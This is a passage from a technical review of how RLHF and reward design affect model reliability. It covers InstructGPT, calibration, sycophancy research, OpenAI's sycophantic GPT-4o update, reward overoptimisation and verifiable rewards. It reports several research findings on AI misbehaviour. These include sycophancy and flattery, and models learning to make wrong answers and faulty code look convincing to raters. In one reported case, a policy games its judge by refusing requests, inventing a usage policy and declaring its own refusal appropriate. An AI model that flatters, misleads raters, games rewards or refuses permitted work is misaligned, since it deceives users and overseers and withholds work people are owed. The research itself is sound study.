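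This loss has no term for truth. Raters tend to prefer the correct version of a statement when they can check it, so the reward model learns to score it higher. Otherwise they judge by visible features such as detail or a confident tone, and the reward model learns to score those features higher instead. The reward model may have learned the right answer in pretraining, but the loss favours using that knowledge only where it helps predict the raters' choice.

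The reward model's training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so "I don't know" has no fixed reward. Its reward depends on how often raters preferred it to the alternatives, and a rater who can't spot a wrong answer has little reason to prefer "I don't know".

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) set the pattern that later chatbots followed. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three stages. First, the contractors wrote good responses, and the researchers used supervised finetuning on about 13,000 prompts to teach the model to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to every pair in each ranking. Finally, the researchers trained the policy with PPO on 31,000 prompts,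 using a KL penalty (β = 0.02) to keep it close to the supervised model.

The contractors' ratings used to train InstructGPT were noisy. Two raters agreed on which response was better 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training group with 70% accuracy. Even so, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

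On tasks such as summarisation, where the output should contain only information from the input, raters also found made-up information less often in InstructGPT's responses (21%) than in GPT-3's (41%). This comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the supervised stage before it, but the public benchmark scores in the table do. They are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with worked examples in the prompt. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and an automatic grader counted the answers that were both true and informative.

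| | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (%) | 25 | 27 | 75 | 69 |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 70 | 66 | 52 | 70 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage (F1) | 35 | 36 | 28 | 33 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 40 | 35 | 27 | 37 |
| HellaSwag, common sense (%) | 79 | 74 | 76 | 82 |

Nearly all the improvement on TruthfulQA came from reinforcement learning. In part, the model learned to be cautious. When prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the PPO model gave true answers 88% of the time, but only 38% of its answers were both true and informative.

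Reinforcement learning also caused large losses in reading comprehension and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. To reduce these losses, they trained the model on text from GPT-3's pretraining set alongside each PPO update. This adds $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(x)]$ to the usual objective, where $x$ is now a pretraining text. They set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every rollout. As the last column shows, this restored most of the lost performance without making raters like the responses less.

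The mix only partly fixed the problem. Without worked examples in the prompt, the final model scored 60 on SQuADv2, compared with 64 for GPT-3, and only 15 on DROP, compared with 28. The supervised model had already fallen to 16 on DROP, so most of that loss came before reinforcement learning. The mix also reversed some of the gain in truthfulness. The TruthfulQA score fell from 75% to 69% at 175 billion parameters, and from 52% to 29% at 1.3 billion, almost as low as the supervised model's 27%.

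A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. On the smallest model, the researchers raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered. This fits the weakness described earlier. The KL penalty measures drift only on the training prompts, which came mostly from customers who wanted text written or ideas suggested, and these prompts cover far less than pretraining text does.

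InstructGPT still made mistakes that seemed to reflect how it was trained. It sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin, and the researchers suspected this was because they had told raters to reward humility. It also accepted false premises, which the researchers attributed to having few prompts with false premises in the training data. For example, when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories.

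### Worse calibration in GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that this kind of training can harm calibration. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of 57 subjects, and used the probability it assigned to each answer letter as its confidence in that answer. The pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, with a calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, which included RLHF, the error rose to 0.074. The comparison does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of supervised finetuning.

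After RLHF, the model's probabilities indicated less reliably which answers were likely to be wrong, but the model had not become less knowledgeable. On average, it scored as well on multiple-choice exam questions as it had before RLHF, and it did much better on TruthfulQA.

The formula for the optimal policy suggests a cause, though OpenAI didn't test it. Suppose a pretrained model gives an answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, and answers of this kind are right 60% of the time. If raters also prefer the answer 60% of the time, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the answer's odds by 58, which raises its probability to 99%. Maximising the reward has therefore made the model overconfident, even though the reward model represented the raters' preferences correctly.

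Later studies disagree about how general the damage is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the GPT-4 result as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. It also points to the chat format as a factor, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that pretrained models are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, even at a billion parameters or fewer, and that post-training can break this calibration. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had better calibration and discrimination than the pretrained ones at every size tested. Poor calibration is therefore a common but avoidable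 risk of post-training.

### Sycophancy

People often like to hear that they are right. A model is sycophantic if it agrees with a user's mistaken belief, drops a correct answer under pressure or flatters the user's work. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) reports sycophancy in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%.

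To see whether human preferences were responsible, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A regression on these labels predicted the raters' choices 71% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, though, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

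The reward model used for Claude 2 had a similar weakness. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts that stated 266 misconceptions and compared the reward model's scores for different replies. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, also chose truthful replies less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

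A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect after optimisation. Suppose a model agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy agrees 94% of the time. If raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time, it would agree 0.4% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state the general rule. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then the change in the rate of agreement is

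$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[A]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(A(y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)$$

Training makes agreement more common exactly when agreement is positively correlated with exponentiated reward among the reference model's own responses. When the penalty β is large, this depends on whether agreeing responses have the higher average reward. When β is small, it depends mostly on which responses have the highest rewards. Suppose half of a model's responses are corrections, each with a reward of 1, and the other half agree with the user. Of the agreeing responses, nine in ten have a reward of 0 and one in ten has a reward of 2. Corrections have the higher average reward, and at β = 1 agreement falls from 50% to 38%. At β = 0.2 it rises to 94%, which a developer who checked only average rewards would not expect.

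Actual preference data is less one-sided than these examples. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how far responses agreed with the user in three datasets. The share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable exceeded the share in which it was less agreeable by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected judgements in five countries. Much of this preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. But on invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

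Sycophancy begins before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families after every stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. After supervised finetuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The benchmark most relevant to factual reliability counts how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. All three finished models did better on it than their pretrained versions.

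This is good evidence that preferences aren't the only cause of sycophancy, but the preference stage in all three families was DPO or a close relative, so the study doesn't test reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. The results could differ there, because a policy that generates its own responses during training can produce flattering ones that no dataset contains. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning progressed. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which agrees with Yang and colleagues. When they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, some kinds of sycophancy decreased.

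### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing on 28 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its explanation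 an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. Automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user data. OpenAI had thus relied on users' approval both as part of the reward and as evidence that training had worked. It later said the decision to release was wrong and promised to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release.

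### More convincing without being more correct

Training on approval may also make errors harder to see, a more serious problem than flattery, which is fairly easy to notice afterwards. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7B model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, another 7B model wrote a program. The researchers trained both models with PPO, then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the results. The readers had 3 minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had 10 minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

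For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of such arguments and one on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they imitated the raters' habits by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. The last column of the table covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

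| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' mistaken verdicts | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, but the trained models became better at defending wrong answers. Before training, a model might argue for one option and end up supporting the other, or invent evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence looked authoritative, with statistics and quotations. Wrong programs became harder to read but passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the full set of tests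 and the original model's passed 58%, yet the trained model's program passed the student's checks and the original's failed them.

The student raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The models were small, and experts with more time might have caught more errors. Still, this is direct evidence that human approval can rise while reliability stays the same, and that a developer who relies on human ratings may not notice.

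### Repairing the signal

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more correct, and when they were wrong they misled raters far less often. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison on their hardest misconceptions, picking the best of 4,096 responses from a model prompted to be sycophantic. About 75% of the responses chosen using the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those chosen using an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored also reduced sycophancy, but by much less than using the ideal judge did.

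Improving the human judgements is one way to get closer to that ideal. The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that the choice of raters and the question put to them matter a great deal, although the two datasets also contain different prompts and responses. Giving raters more time is not enough on its own. The task-specific reward model in the table above learned from raters who had no time limit, and people's approval rate for wrong answers still rose by 24 points. Having several raters judge each response doesn't guarantee an improvement either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can share a bias, which checking their agreement won't remove.

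Developers can also write a rubric describing what a good response must do and have a language model apply it. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in 2023. Given a response and a set of written rules, a classifier labelled the response as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or a harmful answer. OpenAI used the result as an extra reward. A rubric makes the goal explicit, but its wording can reintroduce the fault it was meant to remove. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on rubrics that either stressed or played down each one. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that stressed these values produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement. Stressing randomly picked values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. The increase is modest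 given that the 20 values were chosen to encourage sycophancy, which suggests that a carefully worded rubric can avoid most of the problem.

Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward by subtracting a penalty when a response agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level and otherwise changes the trained policy as little as possible. In the example with the 60% preference for agreement, the penalty would be 0.41, the same as the reward gap that the raters' bias created. The method depends on recognising when the user is wrong, which raters failed to do.

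Reward models that reason or search are meant to supply this missing knowledge. InstructGPT's reward model produced its score in a single pass, but a language model used as a judge can work out which claims are true, looking up documents if necessary, before giving a score. The reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* does this by checking responses against retrieved documents. The judge's instructions still matter, because using a judge of general quality as the reward can increase hallucination. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that first establishes whether each of the user's claims is valid, then classifies how the response treats it. It matched human verdicts on 92% of 299 responses and 93% of a further 99. They used it only to measure sycophancy, not to train a model. Agreement of 92% is good for a measurement, but a policy trained against it would get more reward by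 producing the kinds of response that the grader misjudges.

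## When optimising a reward model stops improving answers

When a policy trains against a fixed reward model, the reward usually keeps rising throughout training. The quality of the answers, as people would judge it, also rises at first, but then peaks and often falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. A developer who watches only the reward can train well past the best version of the model without noticing.

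An overoptimised policy earns high rewards even on new prompts, unlike an ordinary overfitted model, which does well on its training examples and worse on new ones. Overoptimisation can also happen without training the policy. If a program samples many responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward, sampling more responses can eventually make the returned answer worse.

A reward can also be wrong from the start. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments approved many wrong answers, so even a reward model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would have rewarded errors. Overoptimisation is a separate problem that comes from the gap between the reward model and the judgements it was trained to predict, and a developer can easily have both problems at once.

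### Measuring the peak

Collecting human judgements throughout a training run is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the response it scored higher was labelled as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores for the policies' responses.

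They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, samples $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Selecting responses this way still changes their distribution, and the usual formula for the KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold scores closely followed two simple curves:

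$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the reward model. A larger $a$ means faster early gains, and a larger $b$ means an earlier peak. The table shows the best-of-n curve for $a=0.8$ and $b=0.2$, values chosen for illustration. Scores are measured in standard deviations of the gold score, with the original policy at zero.

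| Responses sampled | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

The first ten samples bring most of the gain, and choosing from 60,000 gives worse answers than choosing from ten. The reinforcement learning curve rises and falls over a wider range of KL divergence. With $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$, it peaks at 0.74 when the KL divergence is about 55, and falls to 0.50 at 200.

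Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL divergence of 10 corresponds to a different amount of improvement for each method.

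One question from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top response among 100 described a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The top response among 30,000 was about potholes and scored 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole response higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

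Larger proxy reward models gave higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while $b$ fell smoothly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Beyond that, training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times left it unchanged. A larger policy did not make the problem worse. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

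### Does a KL penalty prevent it?

Random errors in the reward would slow improvement without reversing it. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then the gold score rises, on average, by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to larger errors on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will learn to write answers that are longer than is helpful.

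This explanation makes the KL penalty look like the obvious remedy. The argument runs as follows:

1. The reward model's errors are small on typical responses from the reference model, because it was trained on responses like these.
2. A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference model mostly gives such responses.
3. Errors therefore add little to the policy's average reward, so most of the increase in reward is real.
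4. A large enough β keeps the KL divergence small, and so prevents overoptimisation.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that premises 1 and 2 can be true while 3 is false. A policy that mostly gives typical responses can still give a few strange ones, and if the reward model scores these far too highly, they can account for most of the policy's average score.

A policy can produce such responses more often with very little increase in KL divergence. If a group of responses has probability $q$ under the reference model and the policy raises it to a small probability $p$, the KL divergence is roughly $p\log(p/q)$. The size of the reward doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference model gets a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$. Responses with rewards above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion. A policy that produces such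 responses once in a thousand raises its average reward by more than 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.002. A policy that instead produces responses with rewards above a million once in 100,000 gets the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.0003.

If the chance of a reward above $x$ is instead $e^{-x}$, high rewards are so rare under the reference model that either strategy has a KL divergence of about 10. The result depends on whether the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For heavy-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. If the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the reference model. They call this catastrophic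 Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

They also prove a result in favour of the penalty. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit.

To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The 7B model's rewards for text written by Llama 2 7B Chat were roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the 7B model overrated. A policy that used the best one in 1% of its responses would gain only 0.026 in reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, but catastrophic Goodhart looks unlikely with these reward models. It cannot happen with a bounded reward, such as 0 or 1 for a checked answer.

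Gao and colleagues still saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the reward model's errors depend on the quality of the response. In their example, the reward model makes large errors on middling responses and none on very good or very bad ones. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to overrated middling responses, so quality drops back to the average under strong optimisation.

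Experiments also suggest that the KL penalty is a weak defence. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence rose, but its gold score stayed the same. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that this could depend on the training settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty confines the policy to a smaller region around the reference model, where it still maximises the wrong reward.

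The penalty can even reduce accuracy. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes training with a reward that accepts some hacks as well as correct answers. In one setting, training made the hacks rarer on its own. Raising the penalty's weight, β, to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference model's mix of accepted responses.

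### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, but the proxy reward doesn't show where the peak is. A developer can look for it by collecting new human judgements on saved versions of the policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule for choosing a KL limit in advance. In their theoretical model, $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$ can improve the true reward by at most about

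$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. The limit on $K$ should therefore grow like $\log(pM)$. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons justifies only 4.6 more units of KL divergence.

They tested the prediction about data with a 70B gold reward model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation, although plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. They only selected or reweighted existing responses, so nobody has yet checked the rule by training a policy or asking people to judge the responses.

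### Ensembles of reward models

Some of a reward model's errors come from its random starting values and the order of its training data. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the models' scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

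Suppose the five models score one response 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and another response 1.5 each. The first response has the higher mean, 2 to 1.5, because of a single high score. The second ranks higher if we use the lowest score, 1.5 to 1, or the mean minus half the variance, 1.5 to 0.

Coste and colleagues used a 7B gold reward model and much smaller proxy reward models, and flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement between raters. With best-of-n sampling up to $n$ = 12,500, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation when labels were noisy, but the two cautious methods prevented it. With PPO, the cautious methods needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to stop the gold score from falling, while a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which lowered the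 final score considerably. An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough.

An ensemble of reward models can't correct errors that all its members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in finetuning, but some reward hacking remained in both cases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble converges on the best policy for its members' average reward, which includes any bias they share. This seriously limits factual reliability, because if raters believed a false statement, every reward model trained on their judgements will tend to favour it.

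Ensembles have also done badly in at least one comparison. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a win rate of about 6% on a summarisation task for an ensemble of three 1B reward models that penalised disagreement. The paper's own method suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, and it reached 60% with one reward model. Researchers may tune the alternative less carefully than their own method, but a gap this large suggests that ensembles don't work reliably without tuning. Ensembles can be made to use less compute, though. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three output layers reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models.

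### Reward models that underestimate unfamiliar facts

A reward model that scores factual accuracy will have to score some claims it can't check. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that scoring such claims too high does more harm than scoring them too low. Suppose each true claim in a biography earns 2 points and each false one loses 3. If the reward model scores a false claim as true, the policy gains 2 points for including it, and training teaches the policy to invent more. When a true claim is scored as false, the policy learns to leave it out, which makes the biography less detailed but adds no errors.

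Kang and colleagues had found that finetuned models, when given unfamiliar inputs, tend to fall back on the labels they saw for unfamiliar training examples. They used this to push the reward model's errors towards underestimates. Reward models gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, true or false, when all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, and low scores when all of them were wrong.

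The training data for a conservative reward model therefore needs to include unfamiliar claims, most of them false. Kang and colleagues generated this data with Llama 2 7B, the same pretrained model that the reward model started from. Llama 2's claims about unfamiliar subjects are usually false, and those subjects are also unfamiliar to the reward model. The researchers compared this reward model with a standard one trained on GPT-3.5 responses, which include true claims that are unfamiliar to Llama 2. An automatic fact-checker labelled both sets of responses.

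On unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the reward, but the conservative one did not. The researchers used each reward model to train a policy with PPO to write biographies and summaries of film and book plots. The two policies produced about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model produced far fewer false ones, however unfamiliar the subject. This is encouraging for reliability, but the experiment covered only two narrow tasks and one 7B model. The same fact-checker, which a policy can learn to exploit, also supplied both the training labels and the final scores.

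### Retraining on fresh responses

Developers can also keep the reward model up to date by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retraining the reward model on them before continuing to optimise the policy. The reward model's training data then includes the kinds of response the policy now gives. If the constants $a$ and $b$ stay the same across rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. In the reinforcement learning example above, with $d$ set to the distance of the original peak, a second round would add 0.51, a third 0.30 and a fourth 0.21.

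Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimisation tended to shrink each round, but every design still showed some after the fourth. For most designs, the gains diminished after three rounds, which broadly agrees with the formula. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was the most robust, though it limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover if they had already overoptimised.

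### Do the 2022 curves still hold?

Researchers have seen the gold score rise and then fall with many models. Coste and colleagues reproduced this pattern with open Pythia models, and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* did so with Meta's OPT models. The pattern also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 reinforcement learning formula fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The formula's constants depend on the models and data, so developers can't use constants from one system to find the peak in another.

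The most informative recent replication, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), had mixed results. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a 120-billion-parameter reasoning model, as the gold judge. They trained Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used these models as judges to train Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen policies. Judges that did not reason before scoring reproduced the 2022 pattern, even at 14 billion parameters. The researchers left out the KL penalty by default because they had not seen it improve performance.

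With judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold score rose to a very high level and stayed there because the Llama policy had learned to trick the gold judge. It refused the request, invented a usage policy that prohibited it, and added an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold judge gave these responses high scores even though its instructions included safeguards against such tricks. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative writing comparisons.

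Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might stop holding once policies could manipulate the reward model. Here the gold score never fell, so neither the curve nor a rule for stopping at its peak would have revealed the failure. The usual test of a judge, how well it agrees with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, would not have predicted it either. After finetuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less on that test than in the policies they produced.

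## Rewards for correct answers and the incentive to guess

The Llama policy that tricked its judge earned high scores by refusing requests and praising its own refusals. That trick would fail if a program compared the final answer with a known one. Researchers call a reward computed this way a verifiable reward, and it has become the standard way to train models to reason. It avoids some faults of a learned reward model, but it usually gives "I don't know" the same reward as a wrong answer, so training encourages the model to guess.

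### What an answer key fixes

In mathematics, the model writes its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the answer key, returning 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In programming, the program runs the model's code on a set of tests. The score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a persuasive wrong answer scores no higher than a clumsy one, and agreeing with a user's mistake gets no reward.

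The answer key also stays accurate however much the policy's responses change, because the correct answer to a problem doesn't depend on them. A reward model can become less accurate as the responses change.

Another fault is that the program checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches it through bad reasoning gets the full reward. A weak check can be as misleading as a reward model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model when its programs passed the two simplest tests, it learned to write incorrect programs that people approved. Verifiable rewards also require questions with known answers, so a model trained only with such rewards never practises on questions that nobody can answer.

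How the reward treats abstention matters most for reliability. Suppose that, in 16 rollouts for one question, a policy gives 2 correct answers and 6 wrong ones and says "I don't know" 8 times. In GRPO, the group advantage is about +2.65 for each correct answer and −0.38 for each of the other 14 responses. The update makes "I don't know" less likely, just as it makes wrong answers less likely. If none of the 16 is correct, the model learns nothing from the question, even if half the rollouts were honest abstentions.

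### Why guessing beats abstaining

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains where wrong answers come from and why later training doesn't remove them. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

Their account starts with pretraining, and assumes that the training text contains no errors at all. Imagine a test made up half of true statements from that text and half of random false ones. Let $|E|$ be the number of plausible false statements and $|V|$ the number of valid ones. We can use the language model to sort the test by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Each false statement that passes makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model would write it at least twice that often. True statements that fail also imply errors. A calibrated model gives the low-probability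 statements as much total probability as they have in the training text, and the few true ones among them can account for only a little of it, so the rest goes to false ones. The result is

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated in this sense. A model therefore makes many errors on facts that it can't tell apart from falsehoods. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but a stranger's birthday doesn't. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 2025 preprint of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, describes asking an open-source model for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong.

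Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. The second half of the argument explains why it often doesn't:

1. A question's score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.
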